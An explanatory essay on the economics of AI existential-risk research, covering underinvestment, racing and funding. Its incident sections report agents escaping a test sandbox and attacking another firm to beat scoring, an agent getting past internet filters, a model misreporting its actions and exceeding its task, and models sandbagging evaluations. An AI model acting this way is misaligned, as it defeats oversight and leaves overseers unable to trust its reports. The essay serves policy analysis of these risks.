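# Why companies may underinvest in research on existential risk from AI, and the case for government funding

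## Research on existential risk from AI and who pays for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Researchers in companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies study how that could happen, how likely it is and how to reduce the risk. Much of this research happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies profit if their models succeed, but would bear only a small part of the loss if a model caused a catastrophe. Many economists and safety researchers therefore expect them to spend too little on this research, and conclude that governments should make up the shortfall.

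*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to name a further mechanism that would reach the survivors. Permanent loss of control, the other half of the definition, need not involve any deaths. People might live on, even comfortably, but never again be able to decide what happens to them. Both outcomes differ greatly from what other studies call a catastrophe. An MIT panel of 272 experts, covered in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe.

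### Loss of control and misuse

Experts generally worry that AI could cause an existential catastrophe if humans lose control of very powerful AI or turn it into a weapon, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. For this to happen, a system would first need the capability to undermine control, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to new computers. It would also need a propensity to use that capability, either because somebody directed it to or because it was misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Finally,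 it would need an environment that gives it the opportunity. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) with access to cloud computing accounts has many more opportunities than a customer-service chatbot. Companies have been increasing these opportunities, and some now let agents contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

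In a February 2026 publication, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, but their evidence stopped in December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and to beat it. This was a security breach and nowhere near an existential event, but it makes the earlier reassurance look rather dated.

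A person with bad aims could use a very capable AI to cause great harm even if the AI is not misaligned. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a data centre full of AI systems with the skill of Nobel-level biochemists, which could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. He calls the danger from a superintelligent AI itself more speculative than misuse. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The problem of the survivors seems more serious for misuse, however, since even a terrible pandemic would probably leave some people alive.

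Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, but they call for somewhat different research. It helps in countering misuse to know who can get what out of a model and how to stop them. Loss of control raises the harder question of what a model will do when nobody can stop it.

Nobody can measure the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, so the usual evidence is expert estimates, which vary widely. In the latest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, AI researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).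 Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented. An earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate near 3% for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a newer panel in May and June 2026 about a less severe outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put extinction or loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%, while others called the risk low or said that too little is known to estimate it, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026),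 an economic model of the AI race, starts from a forecasting group's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed.

### What the research covers

Safety research is meant to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI systems, here mainly catastrophic harm. Capability research is meant to make the systems able to do more.

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and theorists in the field try to explain why training so often fails to achieve this. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in its training record would have revealed the error. Theorists try to state formally when this happens,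 so that developers can design training that avoids it.

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. Training adjusts the strengths of a huge number of connections between a model's simple processing units until its outputs improve, so nobody designs the patterns that result. In an image model, for example, the early layers may detect edges and the later ones whole faces. An interpretability researcher might look for the internal pattern that accompanies false statements in a language model, then check whether it also appears when the model generates a message telling its developer that a task is finished. If this worked reliably, developers could judge a model by more than its outputs.

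Evaluation of dangerous capabilities is closer to ordinary product testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and funds safety research, gave two models, both now old, tasks that a system would have to master to copy itself across the internet. They did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but their results on the rest were mixed. Such tests are becoming less reliable because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A low score may therefore mean that a model is harmless, or that it recognised the test and underperformed.

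To quantify the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for estimates under separate scenarios as well as for a single figure. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the known faults of expert surveys, including bias from who chooses to work in the field and from how the question is worded. For example, researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

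Work on society's defences assumes that some of the other measures will fail. For example, hardening a power grid against AI-assisted cyberattack helps no matter which company's model the attacker uses, and even if nobody solves alignment.

The line between this work and capability research is blurry. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly so that the models do what users want, which is an alignment aim and also makes a chatbot worth paying for. But commercial value and alignment can diverge. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. Customers might well be satisfied with a system that safety researchers should still consider inadequate.

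Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this because it improves performance in mathematics and programming, and safety researchers read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Similarly, a government can use a set of hacking tasks as a warning of what a model can do, while a developer can train towards the same tasks. A project's label is therefore a poor guide to its purpose. It seems more useful to ask whether the company would have needed the result for its product anyway.

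### Externalities, public goods and spillovers

Three terms from economics recur in arguments about who should pay, and a block of flats is enough to explain them.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who did not choose the action that caused it. For example, suppose one resident in a block of forty flats charges an electric bicycle in the hallway every night. She gets the convenience, but if the battery catches fire, most of the damage falls on the other thirty-nine households, who had no part in the decision.

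Now suppose an engineer could find out for £400 which chargers overheat, and that the answer is worth £50 to each household. Once it is posted on the noticeboard, every resident can use it, whether or not they paid, and one resident's use doesn't leave less for the others. That makes it a public good. The answer is worth £2,000 to the whole block, five times its price, but the cyclist will not buy it because it is worth only £50 to her. The other £1,950 is the spillover, the part of a finding's value that goes to people other than the one who paid for it.

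The danger from a frontier AI model falls mostly on people outside the company that builds it, and a published safety finding is as useful to competitors as to the company that paid for it. A company can keep its findings secret, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. A secret finding is not a public good, but the safety it provides still is, because if one developer uses the finding to avert a catastrophe, everyone benefits and nobody outside the company pays. Secrecy can protect a company's lead, but the company still cannot charge the public for that safety.

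### Who pays

Portfolio reported that 72% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more or much more AI safety research. Companies, donors and governments currently pay for this research. Companies employ their own researchers, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, whose job is to keep AI systems in line with human values. In September 2026 he said publicly that he puts the probability of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Foundations and rich individuals fund much of the work at non-profits. Governments run testing bodies such as AISI and pay for some outside research.

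Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year.

| Payer | What the money mainly buys | What is public about the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | In-house work on alignment, interpretability and evaluation; safeguards for their own models | No comparable yearly total for safety research |
| Donors | Research at non-profits and universities, including surveys and forecasting | Individual grants, where the donor announces them |
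| Governments | Testing institutes, research grants, international reviews of the evidence | Budgets of single agencies and programmes |
| *For comparison: four big technology firms* | *Capital spending planned for 2026* | *About $725 billion* |

The comparison is loose because capital spending pays for things like buildings and chips, not researchers' salaries, and not all of it is for AI. The four firms also do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, one per cent of their capital spending would be $7.25 billion a year.

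Outsiders cannot check whether companies spend anywhere near such a sum. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But frontier developers do not publish, at least in a form that anyone could add up, how much they spend on safety research, how many people work on it or how much of their computing power it gets. Nor do they separate work on extinction or loss of control from work on everyday faults such as false answers. Even a published total would be of limited help, because a company that trains its chatbot on human ratings could justify counting the whole cost as either safety or product development.

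## Why companies would spend too little

The claim that companies spend too little on safety research rests on reasoning about incentives, because nobody outside the companies can add up what they spend. A company weighs the whole cost of research against only its own share of the benefit. "Too little" means less than the public would want if it could decide and pay as one body, so a company can spend a great deal and still spend too little.

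Five separate mechanisms could lead companies to spend too little on this research, and some are better supported than others. A worked example helps show what each one adds.

### A worked example

Suppose a research project would cut the risk that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%, or by one chance in a thousand. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Governments value small reductions in the risk of death with a figure called the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in US policy. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains the method in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website. Economists infer the figure from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, so it does not put a price on any particular person. If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk, the implied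 value is a thousand times that, or $10 million.

The project is therefore worth $10,000 to each American, and about $3.4 trillion to all 340 million. A company worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the catastrophe gains a thousandth of its value, or $1 billion. The public's gain is 3,400 times larger, even without counting people who live outside the United States or are not yet born.

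Although the private incentive is far too small, $1 billion is still enough to justify a lot of research. If the project cost $500 million, the company would benefit from paying for it without any subsidy, just to protect its own value.

The company might also have three rivals, each worth $1 trillion. If one company pays for the project and the finding makes everyone's models safer, each rival gains $1 billion for free. The table shows the gain left after paying for the project.

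| Cost of the project | One company pays alone | Four companies share the cost | All Americans share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Gains $500 million | Gain $3.5 billion | Gain about $3.4 trillion |
| $2 billion | Loses $1 billion | Gain $2 billion | Gain about $3.4 trillion |
| $100 billion | Loses $99 billion | Lose $96 billion | Gain about $3.3 trillion |

Four companies could probably agree to share the cost of a $2 billion research project. No group of companies would fund a $100 billion project, even though the benefit to the public would be worth more than thirty times the cost. Even the cheapest project could be delayed for a while, because each company would rather wait for another to pay for it.

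In principle, the public could pay the companies to do the research. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who otherwise favours free markets, explains why this does not happen, using the example of a noisy bakery. A few neighbours can bargain with the baker, who might compensate them, perhaps with free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, too many people are affected to negotiate. Bargaining over extinction risk is also difficult because the risk affects people in every country, its effects lie in the future, and people disagree about whether it exists.

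The example assumes that spending a known sum will reduce risk by a known amount, which no researcher can guarantee.

### The loss has a ceiling

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and its shareholders' other assets are protected. Once the damage from an accident exceeds the company's value, it makes no financial difference to the owners whether the damage is $2 trillion or $200 trillion. If the accident would kill everyone, no one would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no additional reason to prevent it.

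The law may be a weak deterrent even against disasters that people survive. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI can be difficult to trace to a specific design choice, and that responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it, those that deploy them and the users. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance might strengthen deterrence against disasters short of extinction. For now, lawsuits over rare disasters are probably not executives' main worry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI firms the most pressing threat to survival is likely to be falling behind competitors.

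The analysis so far assumes that a company cares only about its own market value, but the people who run it would die in the catastrophe too. In the worked example, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gains the company $1 billion. Counting the lives of its 5,000 employees, who value them at the usual $10 million each, adds only $50 million. But if the company has 10 million shareholders and its board looks after their lives as well as their shares, the same cut is worth another $100 billion, and the company would pay for nearly any project in the table.

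Boards don't normally reason like this, and a shareholder who wanted them to would have to persuade the other shareholders. But such reasoning is consistent with economics. One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* asked why a chief executive who values survival and thinks superintelligence is near and dangerous would keep putting the company's resources into capability research. The ceiling on losses explains why the profit motive is too weak to protect the public, but it doesn't answer this question, because it doesn't explain why every other motive would be too weak as well.

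### Findings help rivals

Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 gave economists their standard argument that companies do too little basic research because some of the benefits spill over to others. Leigh applies the same reasoning to dangerous technologies. Investment in defence also benefits rivals and future generations, while investment in capability brings profits or strategic advantage to the investor.

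Research that improves a company's own product repays the company even if others also benefit. Spillovers are largest for general findings that other developers can copy from a paper, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding something.

Research on extinction risk also differs from ordinary research in a way that partly weakens the argument. A carmaker loses sales when its better engine leaks to a competitor, but an AI company benefits when a safety finding leaks, because the competitor becomes less likely to kill the company's own staff and customers. Suppose that in the worked example each of the four companies accounts for a quarter of the 1% risk, and the finding removes a tenth of the risk from each company that uses it. A company that keeps the finding to itself reduces only its own part of the risk and gains $250 million, but it gains the full $1 billion if it gives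 the finding away and the others use it.

A self-interested developer should therefore be quite willing to publish pure safety findings. But because it would also benefit from safety research done by a rival, it has a reason to hope that the rival will pay for the work. A developer has a reason to keep a result secret when the result also makes models more useful, since publishing it would help rivals catch up. Much alignment research improves both safety and usefulness, so this exception may be large.

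### Racing

Safety research often costs a developer more through delay than through direct spending. If a developer holds a model back for three months so that its researchers can study it, a rival may take the market. Suppose the $1 trillion company sees a 5% chance of this and would lose half its value if it happened. The delay would then cost it $25 billion on average, compared with the $1 billion it gains from the lower risk, so it would turn the research down even if somebody else paid for it.

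Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early and influential model of such a race in 2016. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes it as a static game, in which each developer decides only once and the incentive to finish first can lead it to sacrifice safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a related argument in 2019 without a formal model. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises their argument, companies match each other's cuts until they all invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same.

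*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers that have two reasons to rush. Each wants to win the market, and each ignores part of the danger that its speed creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy the prospects of the other two. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the developers get through this period in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

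Removing the contest for the market first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. This share depends on the order of removal, because a developer that ignores most of the danger also reacts more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains only 44%, and developers' disregard for the danger explains slightly more.

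In this model, money for research would not solve the problem on its own. The racing developers devote 5% of their computing power to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all of them raised that share to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If they slowed down to the common pace instead, it would fall to 4.1%.

Part of that comes from the assumptions. Half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power speeds up learning by only about 62%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments taken from a scenario, and the strength of the contest was chosen so that the developers race as fast as they do in that scenario. The model can therefore help to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that one is under way. The common rule is also a fairly modest standard, since it counts only the developers'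 own stakes and leaves out the public's losses.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about some races. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, the firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

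If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better not to race even if the other still raced. The firms then hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

"High enough" can be very high, though. Two evenly matched firms at the safety threshold earn more by keeping to it together than by racing together only if

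λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If both firms race, disaster strikes at rate λ and their profits grow at rate α − β. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of full speed, is g. If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the firms give up five percentage points of growth a year by holding back. Holding back is then more profitable only if racing carries a disaster risk of about 5% a year or more. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore be better off racing even at a 4% annual chance of extinction, which most people would find intolerable.

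The firms in this model do not pay for safety research, so the model does not directly show how much they would spend. But faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which they hold back. Research by outsiders therefore looks rather more useful than it did in the model with three developers, because it could also change how companies behave. Secrecy narrows the range of conditions in which firms hold back, because a firm that can build up a lead before its rival notices has more to gain from abandoning restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that restraint would be easier if firms cared about some of the losses to society.

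Some behavioural evidence supports the basic mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a taste for risk alone could not explain their behaviour. The game was simple, however, and the people who run AI companies have far more at stake and many more options.

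In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing companies soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. This suggests that they could not slow down alone without losing ground, since they would otherwise have less need to call on everyone else. Critics warn, however, that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

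### Future people cannot pay

Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and Leigh notes that trillions more might live if humanity survives. These future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, bargain, sue, buy insurance or pay a company to protect them. The $3.4 trillion in the worked example does not count them.

Philosophers disagree about whether the loss of future lives should count. On the total view, extinction is worse because it also prevents all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Anyone who holds the second view can ignore this reason for underinvestment in the case of extinction. It still matters for permanent loss of control, because future people would exist and have to live with the result.

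Discounting has a similar effect. Economists commonly reduce the value of future benefits by 3 to 5% for each year of delay. This is sensible for sums of money, but Leigh points out that at 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. A company using commercial discount rates would give almost no weight to people in the distant future, even if they could pay.

This is probably the weakest of the five mechanisms as an argument for government funding. Future people have no vote, so a government that answers to living voters may neglect them just as a company does. The case for public funding also doesn't depend on counting them. The factor of 3,400 in the worked example is based only on people alive today, and estimates of how much society should spend can be very large even when they give future generations no weight.

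### No feedback from rare events

Companies learn a lot about ordinary faults from their customers. If a phone catches fire, the company faces complaints, recalls and lawsuits, and the next phone has a better battery. Risks that occur often also leave records. The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to Leigh, and knowing this lets insurers set a price and governments decide how many firefighters to hire. Extinction would leave no such record, and nobody could learn from it afterwards.

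Investors could learn little about the quality of a company's safety research even from a decade without a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. If good research has halved the annual risk to 0.5%, the chance is about 95%. An investor who sees ten quiet years can therefore hardly tell whether a company has done good research, and has little reason to pay more for the shares of one that has.

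Leigh worries that estimates based on so little evidence may be lower than the true risk. They could also be higher, and we can't tell which from the lack of data alone. Companies probably lean towards underestimating the risk because a new product brings visible revenue, while nobody notices a catastrophe that research has prevented. A separate argument for caution applies whether the estimates are too low or too high, because a company that spends too much on safety can cut back later, whereas extinction is irreversible.

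Other industries manage the risk of rare disasters without waiting for one to happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of Bengio and colleagues' review, says that some nuclear regulators make operators calculate the risk of an accident from the plant's design and keep it below a fixed limit. It adds that this is not yet typical for AI because the risks are so hard to quantify. Better research could make them easier to quantify.

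Companies can also learn from near misses. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 taught developers something about what their agents might do, and the harm was bearable. The lack of feedback is therefore most serious for failures that come without any smaller ones first. If AI systems go wrong in mild ways before they go wrong in terrible ones, companies will have both evidence and a commercial reason to act on it, but they would have neither if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to escape control.

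### Dangerous capability and defensive capacity

Leigh combines several of these points in a short formula. The probability of extinction, P, depends on the stock of dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defensive capacity, D:

P = P(A, D)

P rises with A and falls with D. In the case of AI, A includes more powerful and autonomous models, stronger hacking abilities and faster AI-assisted research. D includes alignment research, interpretability, evaluations, monitoring and institutions that are willing to slow deployment when warning signs appear. If M is the effort that goes into reducing the risk, then

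dP/dM = (∂P/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂P/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first term is the reduction in risk from slowing the growth of A, and the second is the reduction from building up D. Leigh claims that markets reward investment in A much more than investment in D. Risk then rises because A grows faster than D, even if both are increasing.

The formula contains no numbers, so a government cannot use it to calculate how much D would be enough. It does show why a large research budget is not proof of safety. A company might double its spending on safety and still make the world more dangerous if its capabilities grow faster than its safeguards.

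A and D are harder to separate in practice than in the notation, since some work, such as training on human ratings, can add to both. Companies therefore produce some defensive capacity as a by-product, mostly the kind users notice, such as fewer offensive or useless answers. They have much less reason to research how a model would behave if nobody could stop it, because customers will never see the difference.

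### Evidence from ordinary harms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more detailed economic model for the faults that customers do notice. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their businesses. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Next, the firms decide whether to do further safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

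Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Suppose there are ten agencies, and extra training by the chatbot provider would cost $600,000 and save each agency $100,000 in accidents. If the provider can capture half of each agency's saving through higher fees, it earns only $500,000, so it doesn't do the training, even though the agencies would have saved $1 million in total. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but they don't reach that outcome by bargaining over fees one by one.

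The agencies themselves, by contrast, are generally led by competition to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. This does not show that they invest too much for the public, since Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. But it does show that competition can raise safety spending as well as lower it, depending on whether safety wins customers.

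Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks, and the result does not easily extend to them. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives bad advice less often because the agency keeps the benefit. It has almost no reason to pay for a slightly lower risk of extinction, because it would benefit just as much if another customer paid. The provider can charge higher fees for preventing ordinary accidents but could charge little extra for reducing extinction risk, so it would probably underinvest by more.

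Bengio and colleagues also treat the problem as a market failure, though they say only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between companies' incentives and the level of risk reduction that would be best for society. Private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Their example is again an ordinary harm. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers a harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the system. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face a similar choice.

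They do not estimate in that discussion how large the shortfall is, or how much of it concerns extinction. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which a simple race-to-the-bottom model would not predict. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether such measures work in the long term.

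## The case that private money is enough

The company in the worked example would pay up to $1 billion for a research project that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in a thousand. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its largest AI safety grant ever was $160 million, so $1 billion would pay for six grants of that size. Private money is enough if companies and donors are willing to give as much as researchers can usefully spend, even if private incentives fall far short of the public benefit.

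### Safety that customers pay for

Business customers already want much of what alignment researchers want. Amodei has argued that companies prefer models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

This demand should grow as AI systems become more autonomous. Suppose an AI agent makes a million payments a year for a bank and oversteps its instructions once per 10,000 payments. The bank would face a hundred unauthorised payments a year and would probably cancel the contract. But a chatbot that misread one question in 10,000 would lose almost no customers. Companies therefore have most to gain from alignment research on autonomous agents, which are also the systems that worry safety researchers most.

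Developers can also suffer from each other's accidents. Anthropic warned in the filing for its initial public offering that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Part of the external cost of an accident would then fall on the whole industry, which gives each developer a commercial reason to want its rivals' models to be safe. This incentive applies only to accidents that customers and regulators would survive.

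Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the business because the work has commercial as well as public value, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. If so, a government that funded the same work might be paying for research the company would have done anyway.

### Models, computing power and staff

Some research is only possible inside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI found in internal tests that a model called GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI never released the model, so no university could have discovered this without the company's help.

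The companies also have far more money for experiments. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The blogger thezvi calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Even Resolution, the non-profit that received the $160 million grant, plans no large training runs and can't match the shares that frontier developers offer their staff, as it acknowledged in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

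This is a good argument for doing some of the research inside companies, but it doesn't show who should pay for it. A government could pay a developer to run particular experiments, or to let outside researchers work with unreleased models. Resolution's plans also suggest such access matters less for theoretical work, which the non-profit hopes to speed up with existing AI systems.

### The people who would die too

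The owners and employees of a frontier developer would also die in an extinction, but counting their lives at the usual $10 million each adds little to the company's gain from reducing the risk. If there are 10,000 of them, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth an extra $100 million. That raises the company's gain from $1 billion to $1.1 billion, which is still less than the project's $2 billion cost.

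This calculation probably understates the motive at some companies, because a few people who are themselves at risk control how other shareholders' money is spent. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This implies that the seven founders own about $140 billion of a $1.5 trillion company, or roughly 9%, so together they lose about nine cents of each dollar Anthropic spends on safety.

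Suppose each founder would give up 1% of a $20 billion fortune for the same small cut in the risk of dying. Together they would accept a loss of $1.4 billion, so they would let the company spend up to $15 billion. That is ten times what profit alone would justify at this valuation, and enough for more than ninety grants like Resolution's. The law might allow this, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its managers must consider certain wider interests as well as profit, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* explains.

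But the same control would let the founders spend very little. A founder who fears extinction and distrusts competitors might decide that staying ahead of them is safest. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. The other owners may care less about safety than the founders do. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

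Employees have not reliably restrained AI companies either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that staff who held valuable shares joined Microsoft in pressing for his return, and that he was back within five days. The board had said only that Altman had lost its confidence, so the staff's support for him is weak evidence of their views on safety. Six months later, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

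The State of AI recounts the case of Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since left. He told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Departures like his put some pressure on a company, because it needs such people and a reputation for caution helps recruit them.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

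After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) of models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen security and monitoring, and said it was ready to slow down again if it could not ensure enough control, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

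In September, another OpenAI agent got past the filters on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and added monitoring meant to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported. By mid-November, the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

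OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model misreported its actions and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

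These decisions were probably expensive. In the earlier racing example, a three-month delay cost the company $25 billion on average, far more than it could gain from a lower risk of extinction. If OpenAI faced similar odds, its financial stake in avoiding extinction can't explain a delay of nearly two months. A simpler commercial explanation is that few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. The cancelled release is therefore good evidence that companies fix faults that matter to both customers and safety researchers. It is much weaker evidence that they fix faults customers would never notice.

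OpenAI has also taken precautions before a released model did any damage. Its tests put GPT-6.2 Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The model was also the company's first public one to reach the "high" level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a developer will act before a disaster, although OpenAI still released the model.

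Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic had incidents too. Its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations that ran without the usual safeguards, and the company then expanded its safety measures. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5, even though Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

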